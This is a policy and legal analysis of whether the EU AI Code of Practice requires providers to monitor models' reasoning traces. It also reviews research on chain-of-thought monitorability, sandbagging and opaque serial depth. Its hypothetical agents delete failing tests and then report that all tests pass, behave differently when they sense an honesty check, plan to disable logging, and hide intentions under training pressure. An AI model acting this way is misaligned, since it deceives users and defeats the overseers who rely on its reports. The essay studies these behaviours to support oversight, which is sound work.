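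The third draft added techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents to the list, but the list still did not mention reasoning. Chains of thought appeared instead in the measures on evaluators' access and on monitoring after release. Under the monitoring measure, signatories "shall, in particular, collect relevant information" about features of closed models that outsiders cannot see, "such as hidden chains-of-thought". This came closer to a duty to look at reasoning than the equivalent passage in the final Code, which merely includes such monitoring in a list of possible methods. However, the drafters noted under the draft measure that it contained no general requirement to use specific techniques, and that signatories could choose suitable methods.

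The third draft also illustrated how a company might handle the risk of losing control of a model, using the example of a model that sabotages its successors by poisoning their training data. The suggested mitigations included "monitoring, AI control protocols, fine-tuning, and security measures". AI control means designing safeguards to hold even if the model tries to defeat them. So by March 2025 the drafters already regarded monitoring as a response to misbehaving models. They did not specify what the monitor would read, and they added that the illustration implied no endorsement.

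Both references to chains of thought entered the list between March and July 2025. The final text has no notes on changes, so any explanation is a guess. One plausible influence is Bengio, who co-authored the position paper and whose working group was responsible for technical risk mitigation.

When the drafters added reasoning transparency to the list in that last round, they also removed the requirement that safety mitigations be state-of-the-art. Under Measure II.6.2 of the third draft, signatories "shall implement state-of-the-art technical safety mitigations". The final Measure 5.1 is more flexible and requires only that the mitigations be appropriate.

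The drafting history supports only limited conclusions. The European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* describes each draft as a work in progress that reflects stakeholders' views. The drafters warned in December 2024 that missing elements might be due to lack of time, so silence about chains of thought in that draft is not evidence that they had considered and rejected the idea. The removal of an explicit requirement is better evidence of rejection, because someone had to decide to take it out.

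### The argument that "appropriate" can require monitoring

The Code might still require reasoning monitoring without naming it, because what counts as "appropriate" can change as practice changes. The glossary defines the word as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A signatory can meet this standard through best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods that go beyond it.

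*Best practice* means the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best "at any given point in time". *State of the art* means the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice.

Suppose a company sells a more dangerous agent than the one that repairs calendars, a coding agent that works for days at a time on customers' servers. Every signatory must assess the risk of losing control of its model, which Appendix 1.4 lists as a systemic risk. The appendix also names deception as a possible origin of that risk, and the glossary's definition of deception includes behaviour that evades oversight. The company screens the agent's actions, but each action looks routine on its own. The company's tests have not ruled out that the agent will work around its restrictions.

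The company's duty can then be derived in two ways. The first relies on best practice, the least demanding of the three ways a measure can be appropriate under the glossary. If the other leading providers accept reasoning monitoring as the best way to catch an agent that hides its intentions, a company that does without it falls below the lowest standard in the definition. It would then have to adopt the practice or find something better, even if the text of the Code had not changed.

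The other relies on recital (a), under which appropriate measures "will often require Signatories to adopt at least the state of the art". The recital makes an exception where a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk, but the company in the example can't claim it. If research has made reasoning monitoring part of the state of the art, the company should use it, whether or not its competitors do.

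Recital (i) strengthens both versions. It requires everyone to interpret the Code's measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and calls this particularly important because AI develops quickly. A company that ignored an effective safeguard because the Code mentions it only as an example would be following the wording of Measure 5.1 but not its purpose. Appendix 1.3 also supports both versions, since it lists a lack of appropriate explainability or transparency among the possible sources of systemic risk.

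However, the definition of best practice depends on what providers accept, which is a weakness because the companies that the Code is meant to restrain help to set the standard. If they all stopped monitoring reasoning because it had become expensive, or because their newest models' traces had become hard to read, it might no longer be best practice. The definition covers all providers of models with systemic risk, including those that have not signed the Code, but it does not specify how many must agree. A provider may also run a monitor without accepting that it is the best available method. What the leading providers do with their models' reasoning is therefore important but not conclusive evidence.

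The state of the art depends less on the industry, because research and governance count too. But by definition it goes beyond best practice, so it no longer includes a technique that every company has adopted. If simple reasoning monitors became universal, the state of the art might mean measuring how much those monitors miss. A company that wanted to satisfy recital (a) would therefore have to keep updating its methods.

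### Replies to the argument

A company could argue that the drafters put reasoning transparency in a category for "emerging" techniques, which were not yet established, and that this is hard to reconcile with the claim that every signatory must use it. For July 2025, this is a good objection if the claim rests on best practice, but a poor one if it rests on the state of the art, since emerging techniques are what one would expect to find at the forefront of research. The objection also weakens with time, because best practice depends on what providers accept now, not on what they accepted when the Code appeared. And the "emerging" label may never have applied to monitoring, if monitoring belongs under example 2.

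Proportionality gives the company a more lasting defence. Under recital (c), mitigation should be proportionate to the risks. Under the third draft's more detailed test, a measure should be suitable and necessary, and its burden should not be excessive in relation to its aim. Running a second model over every trace costs money, uses computing power and may slow the service down. This would be hard to justify for a chatbot that has no tools and answers questions about cooking. The same principle favours monitoring the agent that spends days on customers' servers, because the possible harm is much greater and the burden is small by comparison. Proportionality therefore rules out a uniform duty for all models and uses, but it gives the company little defence in the cases where monitoring would be most useful.

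Recital (f) allows a company to use a different method. If the company can demonstrate equal or better safety through more efficient means, the Code's signatories agree that its method should count as an advance in the state of the art. A company might confine the agent to a sealed environment, or require human approval for any action that the agent can't undo. Either could work well even if the agent doesn't write down what it intends to do. A well-run company would probably make this argument.

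Under recital (f), a company would have to "demonstrate" that its alternative is at least as safe as reasoning monitoring. To do that, it would need some idea of what reasoning monitoring would have caught, which it could learn by running a monitor in its tests and comparing the results. The company may therefore need to monitor its model for a while before it can justify not doing so in daily use.

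The most serious objection is that the commitments explicitly require the state of the art elsewhere, but not for mitigations. The Safety and Security Framework, the document in which a company explains how it manages systemic risk, must be state-of-the-art. Model evaluations, methods for modelling and estimating risk, and techniques for testing mitigations must all be "at least state-of-the-art". The mitigations themselves need only be appropriate, and the drafting history shows that the drafters deliberately removed a stricter requirement. Recital (a) can't easily restore that requirement. The recital also uses the word "often", not "always", and recitals only record what the signatories "recognise", whereas the measures set out what they "will" do.

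This objection largely defeats the argument from the state of the art. It is weaker against the argument from best practice, because the drafters had also changed what "state-of-the-art" meant. In the second draft, the term referred to the "best-known procedures" for mitigating systemic risks. In the third, according to the drafters' notes, the definition took industry consensus into account. Both definitions are close to what the final glossary calls best practice. The drafters may have seen that "state-of-the-art" now meant something more ambitious, and chosen "appropriate" so that signatories could still meet the older, lower standard. If so, Measure 5.1 still requires at least best practice.

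The argument therefore does not establish a general duty, but it could succeed against a particular company. The AI Office would have to show that the company's mitigations left the risk from a particular model unacceptable, or fell short of what other providers accept as best. Showing that nobody read the traces would not be enough. In the coding agent example, the AI Office would have a strong case if the agent's actions revealed nothing, its reasoning revealed a great deal, and the company had no other safeguard that worked. The strength of such a case depends largely on how much misbehaviour reasoning monitors detect in practice.

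Before release, a signatory must give the AI Office a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The signatory must also keep track of its reasons for choosing a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative one, and provide them on request. It does not have to explain why it rejected each example in Measure 5.1, but if it relied on screening the agent's actions, it would have to describe the limitations of that screening.

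Under the final safety chapter, adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. A signatory could in principle satisfy Measure 5.1 without a reasoning monitor and still face questions about whether it had done enough under Article 55. The third draft also stated that the absence of a specific measure did not absolve providers of their responsibility to mitigate systemic risks, but the final chapter leaves that sentence out.

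The AI Office could also state its expectations in advance. Under recital (i), signatories must interpret the safety chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act. If that guidance described reasoning monitoring as an appropriate mitigation for agents with access to outside systems, a signatory that ran such an agent without it would need a very good alternative. The guidance would remove most of the doubt about what "appropriate" means for these agents, though it could not turn an example into an absolute duty.

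## Measure 3.5 and Appendix 3: hidden reasoning after release and access for evaluators

Measure 3.5 is the closest the Code comes to a duty to monitor reasoning. It belongs to Commitment 3, on analysing systemic risks, and deals with post-market monitoring, which the glossary defines as monitoring a model from the time it goes on the market until the provider retires it. The measure therefore does not cover a model that a company has so far used only internally.

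Under Measure 3.5, signatories "will conduct appropriate post-market monitoring". This monitoring must gather information about the model's capabilities, tendencies and effects, cover the signatory's own products, and "take into account the exemplary methods listed below". Most of the eleven methods depend on people outside the company. These methods include user feedback, reporting channels, bug bounties, public leaderboards, and searches of forums and known malware for signs of misuse.

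The eleventh of the example methods is to monitor aspects of a model that matter for systemic risk and that third parties cannot see. Samwald and colleagues give one example, the hidden chains of thought of models whose parameters the public cannot download. A signatory could adopt this method and study something else instead, such as the model's internal activations.

### What "take into account" demands

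The glossary does not define "take into account", but the Code also uses the phrase for signatories that cannot find qualified outside evaluators before release. They must take the resulting uncertainty into account when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, which means they must consider it but may still find the risk acceptable. Read the same way, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to consider monitoring hidden reasoning but lets them decide whether to do it.

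The Code does not require signatories to give a written reason for each method they reject. However, Measure 10.1 requires them to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation, so that they can prove to the AI Office that they follow the Code. If an agent has access to customers' servers, the decision whether to read its reasoning is hard to dismiss as minor. A company with no record of that decision would also struggle to prove that it had considered the method. In practice, it has to consider the method and be able to justify not using it.

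A short internal memo might be enough. It could record that the company read several thousand traces from its own tests, learned nothing from them that its action logs had not already shown, and therefore chose to rely on the logs.

The word "appropriate" limits this freedom, because the monitoring as a whole must be suitable for finding out whether a risk has become unacceptable. In the calendar example, user feedback wouldn't help, since the agent tells the user that all tests pass. Bug bounties and incident forms would probably fail for the same reason. If all of a signatory's methods would miss the problem in this way, and the agent is dangerous enough to pose a systemic risk, the signatory has little basis for rejecting the eleventh method. This argument is stronger than the similar one about mitigations under Measure 5.1, because the purpose of Measure 3.5 is to gather information,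 and traces are a direct source of it.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, has published an example of how the measure might look as company policy. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is written from the perspective of a fictional developer and draws mainly on the Code. The developer undertakes to analyse hidden reasoning traces as part of "technical monitoring where feasible". This goes further than considering the method, but it adds a condition of feasibility that Measure 3.5 does not contain. METR warns that the document does not represent its recommendations and may not fully comply with the Code, so it is only modest evidence of what the measure requires.

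The AI Office could settle the question. It chairs a Signatory Taskforce, which the European Commission says exists to help signatories apply the Code coherently. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter, in a statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, have also called for continuing guidance from the AI Office on how to comply as the technology develops.

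### Why the example covers only closed models

When a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone with enough hardware can run the model and read everything it writes, including its reasoning traces. Outside researchers can then check whether the traces show plans to cheat or have become harder to follow. The provider of a closed model decides whether outsiders see the full trace, a summary or nothing. If it hides the traces, they go unread unless the provider reads them itself.

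This distinction is slightly too simple. A researcher who downloads an open model can see the traces it writes in response to their own prompts, but not the traces it writes for customers who use it through the provider's programming interface (API). Those are as hidden as a closed model's. Only the example is limited to closed models. The method covers anything relevant that third parties can't see, so a company with an open model may still have reason to consider its customers' traces.

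### Gathering information without intervening

A signatory can use the eleventh method without stopping an agent. Post-market monitoring is meant to show whether a risk may have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. Signatories must also use their best efforts to gather information for forecasting when their models will reach higher levels of risk. A company could do all this by reading a random sample of last month's traces, even if the calendar agent in one of them had deleted its test weeks earlier. A monitor that blocks the deletion would be a mitigation under Commitment 5, and Measure 5.1 leaves the choice of mitigation to the signatory.

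The company may still have to act on what it finds. Suppose the sample shows an agent regularly planning to conceal its failures in software that runs hospitals. Under Measure 1.2, the company must consider such results when it implements mitigations. If the risk is no longer acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and to implement mitigations before it proceeds. Because a duty to intervene can arise from what a company learns, a careless company unfortunately has a reason not to look for such problems.

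The Code does not specify how many reasoning traces a company should read, how often, whether a person or a program should read them, or what to look for. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), the founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, described post-market monitoring as letting people report vulnerabilities and checking the API for customers who try to build weapons. Those checks target users who misuse the model. Reading hidden reasoning can also reveal misbehaviour by the model itself when the user has asked for nothing wrong.

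**The provider's own products.** Point (3) of Measure 3.5 applies when a signatory provides or deploys AI systems that contain its own model. The calendar agent, for instance, is a system that combines a model with software, tools, instructions and permission to edit files. If the company that developed the model also sells this agent, its post-market monitoring must include the model as it works inside the agent.

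Point (3) is compulsory but does not specify a method, so a provider could use action logs. It still matters for reasoning monitoring because providers are best placed to monitor reasoning in their own products. They have the trace and the action log and know which tools the agent could use, so they can compare what the agent planned with what it did. When a customer builds a product on the API, the provider may see the text that passes through its servers but not know what the customer's software did next. Point (3) does not cover the customer's product, although the general duty to gather information about the model's effects still applies.

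### Access for outside evaluators after release

Whatever it decides about its own monitoring, a signatory must let certain outsiders see its model's reasoning. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators "adequate free access" to three things for each systemic risk:

- the most capable version of the model on the market;
- that version's chains of thought, "if available";
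- the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations and, "as available", its chains of thought.

The last of these is often a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Evaluators need it because a refusal reveals little about what a model could do if someone got around its safeguards.

Brundage (2026) argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. For example, a company's claim that its agent never conceals failed tests is hard to check from the agent's answers alone, but an evaluator who can also read its reasoning traces has a better chance.

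The evaluators also have some protection. The company may not train its models on their tests without permission, and it may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, provided they follow rules of conduct. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. But the company selects the evaluators, using criteria it writes and publishes itself, and the Code does not define an "adequate number" of them. Campos points out that evaluators have traditionally had very little bargaining power, because a company can simply stop working with those who are too critical. He expects the Code to improve this but not fully fix it.

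A summary alone would hardly satisfy the duty, because Measure 3.5 refers to the chains of thought themselves and the access must be adequate. A summary of the calendar agent's trace, for example, might state that the agent "considered changes to the date parser and then resolved the failing test", which leaves out the part that matters. METR's fictional developer addresses this by telling evaluators whether the traces they receive are summarised or altered.

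### The exception for similarly safe or safer models

A signatory does not have to give outside evaluators this access if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for the same risk. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared, or have completed the full risk assessment. Under Appendix 2.2, the newer model must raise no materially different risk scenario, score no higher on relevant benchmarks apart from negligible or harmless differences, and have no known feature that could foreseeably and materially increase the risk.

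Campos uses Anthropic's models as an example. If the company can show that Opus, its largest model, is safe, and if it applies similar mitigations to the smaller Sonnet and Haiku, it has little left to do for those two.

Under the last condition, a company might lose the exception for a less capable model if much of that model's reasoning is unwritten. Suppose a company's smaller model scores lower than its reference model on every benchmark but does much of its reasoning without writing it down. If the company relies on a reasoning monitor to keep the risk acceptable, the monitor will work less well on the smaller model. The company would then know of a difference in architecture that could increase the risk.

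The exception applies only to access for outside evaluators. The company must still conduct post-market monitoring of the smaller model and consider the eleven methods.

### Access during model evaluations

Appendix 3 sets the rules for the thorough evaluations that signatories carry out before releasing a model, and again when major changes require a new full assessment. Appendix 3.4 requires signatories to give their own evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including chains of thought "as appropriate". Appendix 3.5 extends this requirement to independent external evaluators. A signatory must involve such evaluators unless the model is similarly safe or safer, or the signatory has searched early and found nobody qualified.

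The words "as appropriate" make this duty weaker than the one in Measure 3.5. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for the purpose, so a team testing whether a model deceives its overseers would have a strong claim to see the traces, while a team testing whether it knows how to make a nerve agent might learn enough from its answers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists chains of thought among its examples of adequate access. That summary is fair, but the Code's definition of "including" makes access to the traces part of the required minimum whenever it is appropriate.

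The Code gives evaluators a firmer right to traces after release than before it, which is odd because findings before release could still keep a dangerous model off the market. The difference may be smaller in practice, since a company that has to prepare this access for after release could easily offer it earlier. The company must also describe in its Model Report what access it gave internal and external teams, or have the external evaluators inform the AI Office directly. The AI Office can therefore find out if a team looking for deception never saw the traces.

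### Reasoning traces as evidence that a test is sound

Evaluations must have *internal validity*, meaning that their results are as accurate as possible in the test setting and free from flaws in method. The glossary lists ways to show this, such as using large enough samples, repeating tests under different conditions and keeping test questions out of the training data. The list also includes legible and representative reasoning traces, but these are optional because the glossary introduces the list with "may be shown by, e.g.".

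For some tests, reasoning traces would be hard to replace. Suppose the calendar agent deletes a test in only 2 of 100 trials, but in most of the others its trace contains a remark such as "this looks like an honesty check, so I should repair the code properly". The 2% rate would then be a poor guide to how the agent behaves with customers. A sample of 10,000 trials would be just as misleading, and a team that saw only the agent's actions might never notice the problem.

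Appendix 3.2 adds a stricter requirement that signatories use "at least state-of-the-art techniques" to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for instance by *sandbagging* (deliberately performing badly). Its examples of suitable techniques, such as fine-tuning the model or changing its tools, do not include reading traces. But the drafters removed the state-of-the-art standard from Measure 5.1, and it still applies here. If reading traces is now part of the state of the art in detecting sandbagging, a signatory that omits it from its evaluations has a weak case that it complies. The case for an implied duty to read reasoning is therefore stronger for tests than for daily use.

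Popular benchmarks can't fill the gap. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists. None of the questions tested whether a model can evade human oversight. The six benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning and bias, so the finding does not extend to specialised safety tests, the tests in which evaluators would read traces.

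### What "if available" means when a model writes little

METR paraphrases "if available" as "where they exist". That is the natural reading, but the drafters used "if it exists" in the same passage for the helpful-only version of a model, so they may have meant something different by "available". A trace could exist but be unavailable, for example if the company's software discards it as soon as the model answers. This should rarely matter for evaluators, because their tests produce new traces that the company can save.

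The passage exists to give evaluators something the company hides from the public, so "available" can hardly mean "available if the company chooses to share it". If it did, any company could escape the duty by refusing.

If a model writes no reasoning, the company has nothing to hand over, and the Code does not require it to build a model that reasons in text. Many models have a setting that changes how much reasoning they write, and evaluators could ask for the setting that produces the most. They should also test the setting that customers use, because Appendix 3.2 requires evaluations to match the model's expected use. In that setting, the reasoning may be short or missing.

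Latent reasoning is the harder case, because the duty to share chains of thought would have no effect when it was most needed. Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams may also need access to activations, gradients and "other technical details", which is a partial substitute. But activations are large arrays of numbers, and finding a plan in them is much harder than reading one in English.

METR's fictional developer would also have to answer questions from evaluators, which METR drew partly from its own evaluation of GPT-5. They include whether the model does unusually large amounts of computation between visible tokens, and whether it can pass information forward other than through the text. The developer would also have to disclose anything that might make the traces "misleadingly legible, faithful, or innocuous", such as having penalised the model for writing about deception. The Code contains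 no such list of questions and disclosures. A signatory could comply with the wording of Measure 3.5 by handing over traces that its training had made worthless as evidence, although that access would be hard to call adequate.

### A provider that hides its traces and runs no monitor

Suppose a signatory sells access to its most capable closed model through an API that shows customers only the answers. The company stores the reasoning traces for a month, and nobody reads them. Assume also that no exception applies.

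It **must**:

- conduct appropriate post-market monitoring of some kind, which has to cover any product of its own that uses the model;
- publish criteria for selecting outside evaluators, and give an adequate number of them free access to the model, its least restricted version and the traces of both;
- give the teams that evaluate the model before release access to its traces where their tests need it, and ensure that the AI Office learns what access they had.

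Under Measure 3.5, a signatory must consider monitoring the hidden reasoning traces itself. It must consider this again under Measure 9.1, which applies the same eleven methods to keeping track of serious incidents. It should record its reasons in both cases.

It **may omit**:

- a monitor that reads traces as the model writes them and blocks bad actions, if its other mitigations keep the risk acceptable;
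- any routine reading of customers' traces, if its other monitoring is adequate;
- showing the traces to customers.

A company could therefore comply with Measure 3.5 even if only outside evaluators read its model's reasoning after release. If an evaluator reported that the model had planned to switch off logging, the company would have to reconsider its reasons for not reading the reasoning itself. Measure 3.5 gives evaluators access to the model and its chains of thought but doesn't mention customer records, so they would probably see only traces from their own tests. Only the company can find out whether the model behaves differently with real customers.

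### The privacy objection

The best reason for a company not to read customers' traces is that they contain a lot of personal information. A trace repeats much of what the user wrote and may add guesses about the user. If someone asks a chatbot about nausea and travel insurance without mentioning a pregnancy, the model may well speculate about one in its reasoning. A hidden trace can therefore contain more sensitive information than the conversation the user sees.

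The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to this information, even when only a program reads it. A company needs a legal basis for processing personal data and may use no more than its purpose requires. Health information and some other sensitive data have stricter rules. According to recital (d) of the Code, other EU laws complement the safety chapter, so signing the Code doesn't exempt a company from the GDPR.

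The Code's cautious wording makes the legal problem slightly worse. The GDPR lets a company process personal data when the law obliges it to, but neither the AI Act nor the Code clearly requires reasoning monitoring, so a company would have difficulty relying on this basis. It would more likely have to argue that it has a legitimate interest in preventing harm, and that its users' interests do not outweigh it. That argument is much easier to make for an agent that can break into computer systems than for a chatbot that people consult about their health.

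Supporters of monitoring can reply that a company can learn from traces without collecting all of them. The ninth method in Measure 3.5 is "privacy-preserving logging and metadata analysis" of a model's inputs and outputs, and a company could apply the same approach to reasoning. A program could scan each trace, save only a risk score, and delete the text. Staff would read a trace only after the program had flagged it, with names removed where possible. The company could also limit monitoring to agents with powerful tools, and start with internal use, where no customer data is involved.

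These methods reduce the intrusion but don't remove it, because someone still has to read the flagged traces closely enough to judge them, and some flags will be false alarms about innocent users. Metadata alone has limited use, since the length of the calendar agent's trace would not reveal its plan to delete the test.

The Code sets similar limits elsewhere. Evaluators who come across confidential user data must collect only what they need, not share it, and delete it as soon as the law allows. Signatories may redact their incident reports as far as other EU law requires. Both rules let people use sensitive material for safety work within limits, which is a reasonable model for reading reasoning traces.

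Privacy is a good reason to store few reasoning traces and to restrict who may read them, but a weaker reason to read none, particularly at a company that already scans the same customers' prompts and answers for misuse. Such a company already processes most of the personal data involved and would have to explain why the traces are different.

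## Tests of how much reasoning monitoring detects

In almost every published test, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning catches more misbehaviour than one that reads only its actions and answers. The difference depends on the model, the task and how much the model writes. These results are relevant to Measure 5.1 because a monitor that misses most of the danger is unlikely to count as an "appropriate" mitigation.

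The main study is OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025). OpenAI built 13 evaluations with 24 test environments and ran them on its own reasoning models, including o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 Thinking. It also tested three models from other developers whose full reasoning it could read: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the scores are out of date, but the method is still in use and OpenAI has applied it to later models.

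### Three kinds of test

To score a monitor, a tester must know from another source what the model did. OpenAI's three kinds of test differ in how the tester finds this out.

In an *intervention* test, the tester changes one thing in the prompt and checks whether the monitor can find the change's influence in the model's reasoning. For example, the tester might hint in a multiple-choice question that the answer is B. If the model then chooses B far more often, the hint must have influenced it, and the monitor should be able to detect that influence in the reasoning.

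A *process* test uses problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires one of two theorems. Experts list the solutions in advance, and the monitor has to work out which steps the model took.

An *outcome-property* test uses something the tester can check in the model's output. In the calendar example, comparing the files before and after would prove that the agent had deleted the test. The monitor has to detect the deletion from the reasoning, the actions or both.

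The outcome-property tests are the most relevant to the Code, because many of them involve actual misbehaviour such as cheating. The other two kinds mostly measure how completely a model writes down what influenced it.

### How OpenAI scores a monitor

OpenAI's metric is called g-mean². Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, give the formula in its simplest form:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

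The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of harmless runs that it doesn't flag. The score is the product of the two, so a monitor that flags every run scores 0, because its TPR is 1 but its TNR is 0. A monitor that flags half of all runs at random scores 0.25, so only a score well above that is good evidence that a monitor can tell bad runs from harmless ones.

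Models answer partly at random, so intervention tests have to compare answer rates over repeated runs. OpenAI runs each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it. If the model chooses answer B in 24 of the runs with the hint and 6 of those without, the hint has raised the rate from 20% to 80%, and about three quarters of the 24 answers are due to it. Nobody can tell which ones, so the tester can score the monitor only on the group as a whole.

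Chance can make a hint seem to have an effect when it has none, and then the monitor has nothing to find. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this distorted one test of *sandbagging* in the team's original study. Late in training, the model had largely stopped sandbagging and the remaining "cases" were mostly noise, but the test appeared to show that the model had become harder to monitor. The team now uses 60% of the runs to decide whether the hint had an effect and the rest to calculate the score. With this correction, too few valid questions remained late in training to report any score, and the apparent decline in monitorability disappeared.

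The correction also makes models harder to compare. A hint that sways one model may not sway another, so two models' scores can be based on different questions. A regulator should therefore be cautious about any claim that one company's model is a few points more monitorable than another's.

### What reading the reasoning adds

OpenAI found that monitoring the chain of thought worked far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone. It describes most of the leading reasoning models it tested as fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. In one clear exception, the monitor could rarely tell from the reasoning when a model adjusted its moral judgement to please the user.

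OpenAI reported the size of the gain mostly in charts. METR (2025) gives more precise figures from a different set of 10,919 agent transcripts, which covers 21 models and 403 software and research tasks. At a false alarm rate of 5% on harmless runs, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad ones. These monitors could read the reasoning wherever it was available, which METR found particularly important for detecting sandbagging. This is plausible because a model that fails on purpose may take the same actions as one that tries and fails.

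Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, probably because they wrote down more of what mattered. OpenAI also tried asking a model follow-up questions after it had finished, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", and monitoring the new reasoning as well. This helped, especially when the model had first reasoned briefly. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning behind the follow-up answer rather than the answer itself. The results are preliminary, but the technique could suit a company that can't examine every run closely, because the company would need to ask only about suspicious runs.

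Larger models were generally better monitors, and reasoning monitors improved when given more time to reason, especially when they could read the monitored model's chain of thought. These results are encouraging for companies that want to use an older, trusted model to monitor a more capable one, though OpenAI could test this only with models from 2025.

### The effect of reinforcement learning

Korbak and colleagues worried that more reinforcement learning would make reasoning less readable. OpenAI checked this in two of its large training runs and found that monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI cautions that it tested only two runs and that much longer training might still reduce monitorability.

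Xiong and colleagues studied the same question in more detail on two small open models with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. They trained versions of each on mathematics, code, science, instruction-following or a mixture, rewarding only correct answers and proper formatting. They then tested whether a monitor could detect the influence of hints. Averaged over both models, training on the full mixture raised g-mean² by 0.15 in the first 300 steps and by another 0.09 in the next 500. Training on mathematics alone raised it by 0.11 at first, but it then fell by 0.04.

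The early gain is real, but it depends on the training data. In one case, training on science made the 4-billion-parameter model harder to monitor on code. Some versions also became better at a task while their reasoning became less informative about it. Monitorability was consistently lower on harder problems, which is a concern because dangerous tasks are likely to be hard. The best version of the larger model scored only 0.64, with a modest open model as the monitor. These scores are a poor guide to how monitorable a frontier model would be, but they are a good reason not to assume that monitorability improves as models do.

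Both studies looked at training that did not grade the reasoning itself. Davies and Bearman (2026) warn in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that if a developer does penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model can learn to hide its intentions without changing its behaviour.

### Model size and the "monitorability tax"

A larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. To measure this effect, OpenAI trained a family of models, the largest with about 100 times as much pretraining computation as the smallest. It gave them all the same reinforcement learning and compared them at equal levels of capability.

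In general, a small model that reasoned for a long time could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and its reasoning was easier to monitor. OpenAI uses the term *monitorability tax* for both the extra computing power this requires and the small loss of capability.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's large model solves 70% of a set of problems after brief reasoning. If the company spends more on computing to let the model think for longer, the score rises to 74%. If it spends the same money on a smaller model that writes out much more of its reasoning, the score is only 71%. By choosing the smaller model, the company gives up three percentage points (the "tax") for a model that it can monitor more reliably. Customers may also have to wait longer for an answer, which OpenAI did not take into account.

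Given this finding, a company that says its model writes too little reasoning for a monitor to be useful may be able to offer a smaller model for the riskiest work, or require more reasoning there. Whether this is proportionate depends on the size of the tax, and OpenAI's evidence on that is limited. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well. It also measured capability only in mathematics, science and coding, the subjects it had trained the models on.

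### Faithfulness, necessity and legibility

A monitor can succeed even if the model's written reasoning is incomplete. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. Its trace is not fully faithful, but any monitor that knows the multiplication table can follow it. OpenAI therefore measures monitorability directly and treats unfaithfulness as a problem only when it misleads the monitor.

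In the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported a drop in a test on health questions where the prompt included a patient's own guess at the diagnosis. In its reasoning, the model treated the guess warily and did not visibly rely on it, so the monitor reasonably concluded that the guess had played no part. Yet the model chose the patient's diagnosis more often when the prompt contained it. OpenAI checked the cases by hand and attributed the drop to lower faithfulness. Nothing harmful happened in this test, but a monitor would miss a dangerous influence in the same way.

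The position paper's answer to such cases was that a model has to write out its reasoning when the task is hard enough. A newer paper, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), casts some doubt on how much protection this offers. It uses a version of OpenAI's score that counts only the cases where the model needs its chain of thought to reach the answer. The monitor should do best in these cases, but the paper still reports failures. This result shows that such failures are possible, but it doesn't show that they are common.

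Davies and Bearman propose scoring the legibility of reasoning traces from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A language model would assign the scores after the developer had checked its ratings against those of human readers. They recommend several tests for faithfulness because no single test detects every way a trace can mislead. No leading developer reports such a full set of tests.

### Opaque serial depth

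The tests so far need a finished model. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a measure that can be calculated from the model's design alone. This measure is the largest number of consecutive steps a model can take before it has to produce something a human can read.

*Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of steps in a model's computation between two readable points, usually two tokens. Each step is a simple operation on at most two numbers, and operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers therefore takes two steps, one to add them in pairs and one to add the two sums. A tiny network with two hidden layers of four neurons has a depth of at most 9.

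For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the upper limit on depth is 4,490 steps for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion, so 27 times as many parameters give only about 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the length of the text adds just 20 steps in the largest version. This supports the argument that ordinary Transformers, even large ones, need their chain of thought for long sequences of reasoning.

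Other designs can give completely different results. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens in the text, D the width of the model's internal states, and C the number of steps in its chain of thought.

| Design | How opaque serial depth grows | What this means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Transformer | L × (log T + log D) | The model can go through its layers once before it writes a token |
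| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D | Unwritten reasoning can continue from one token to the next |
| Latent chain of thought | L × C × (log T + log D) | Every unwritten step adds another pass through all the layers |
| Memory that humans cannot read | No limit from L, T and D | The model can build on unwritten work from earlier tasks |

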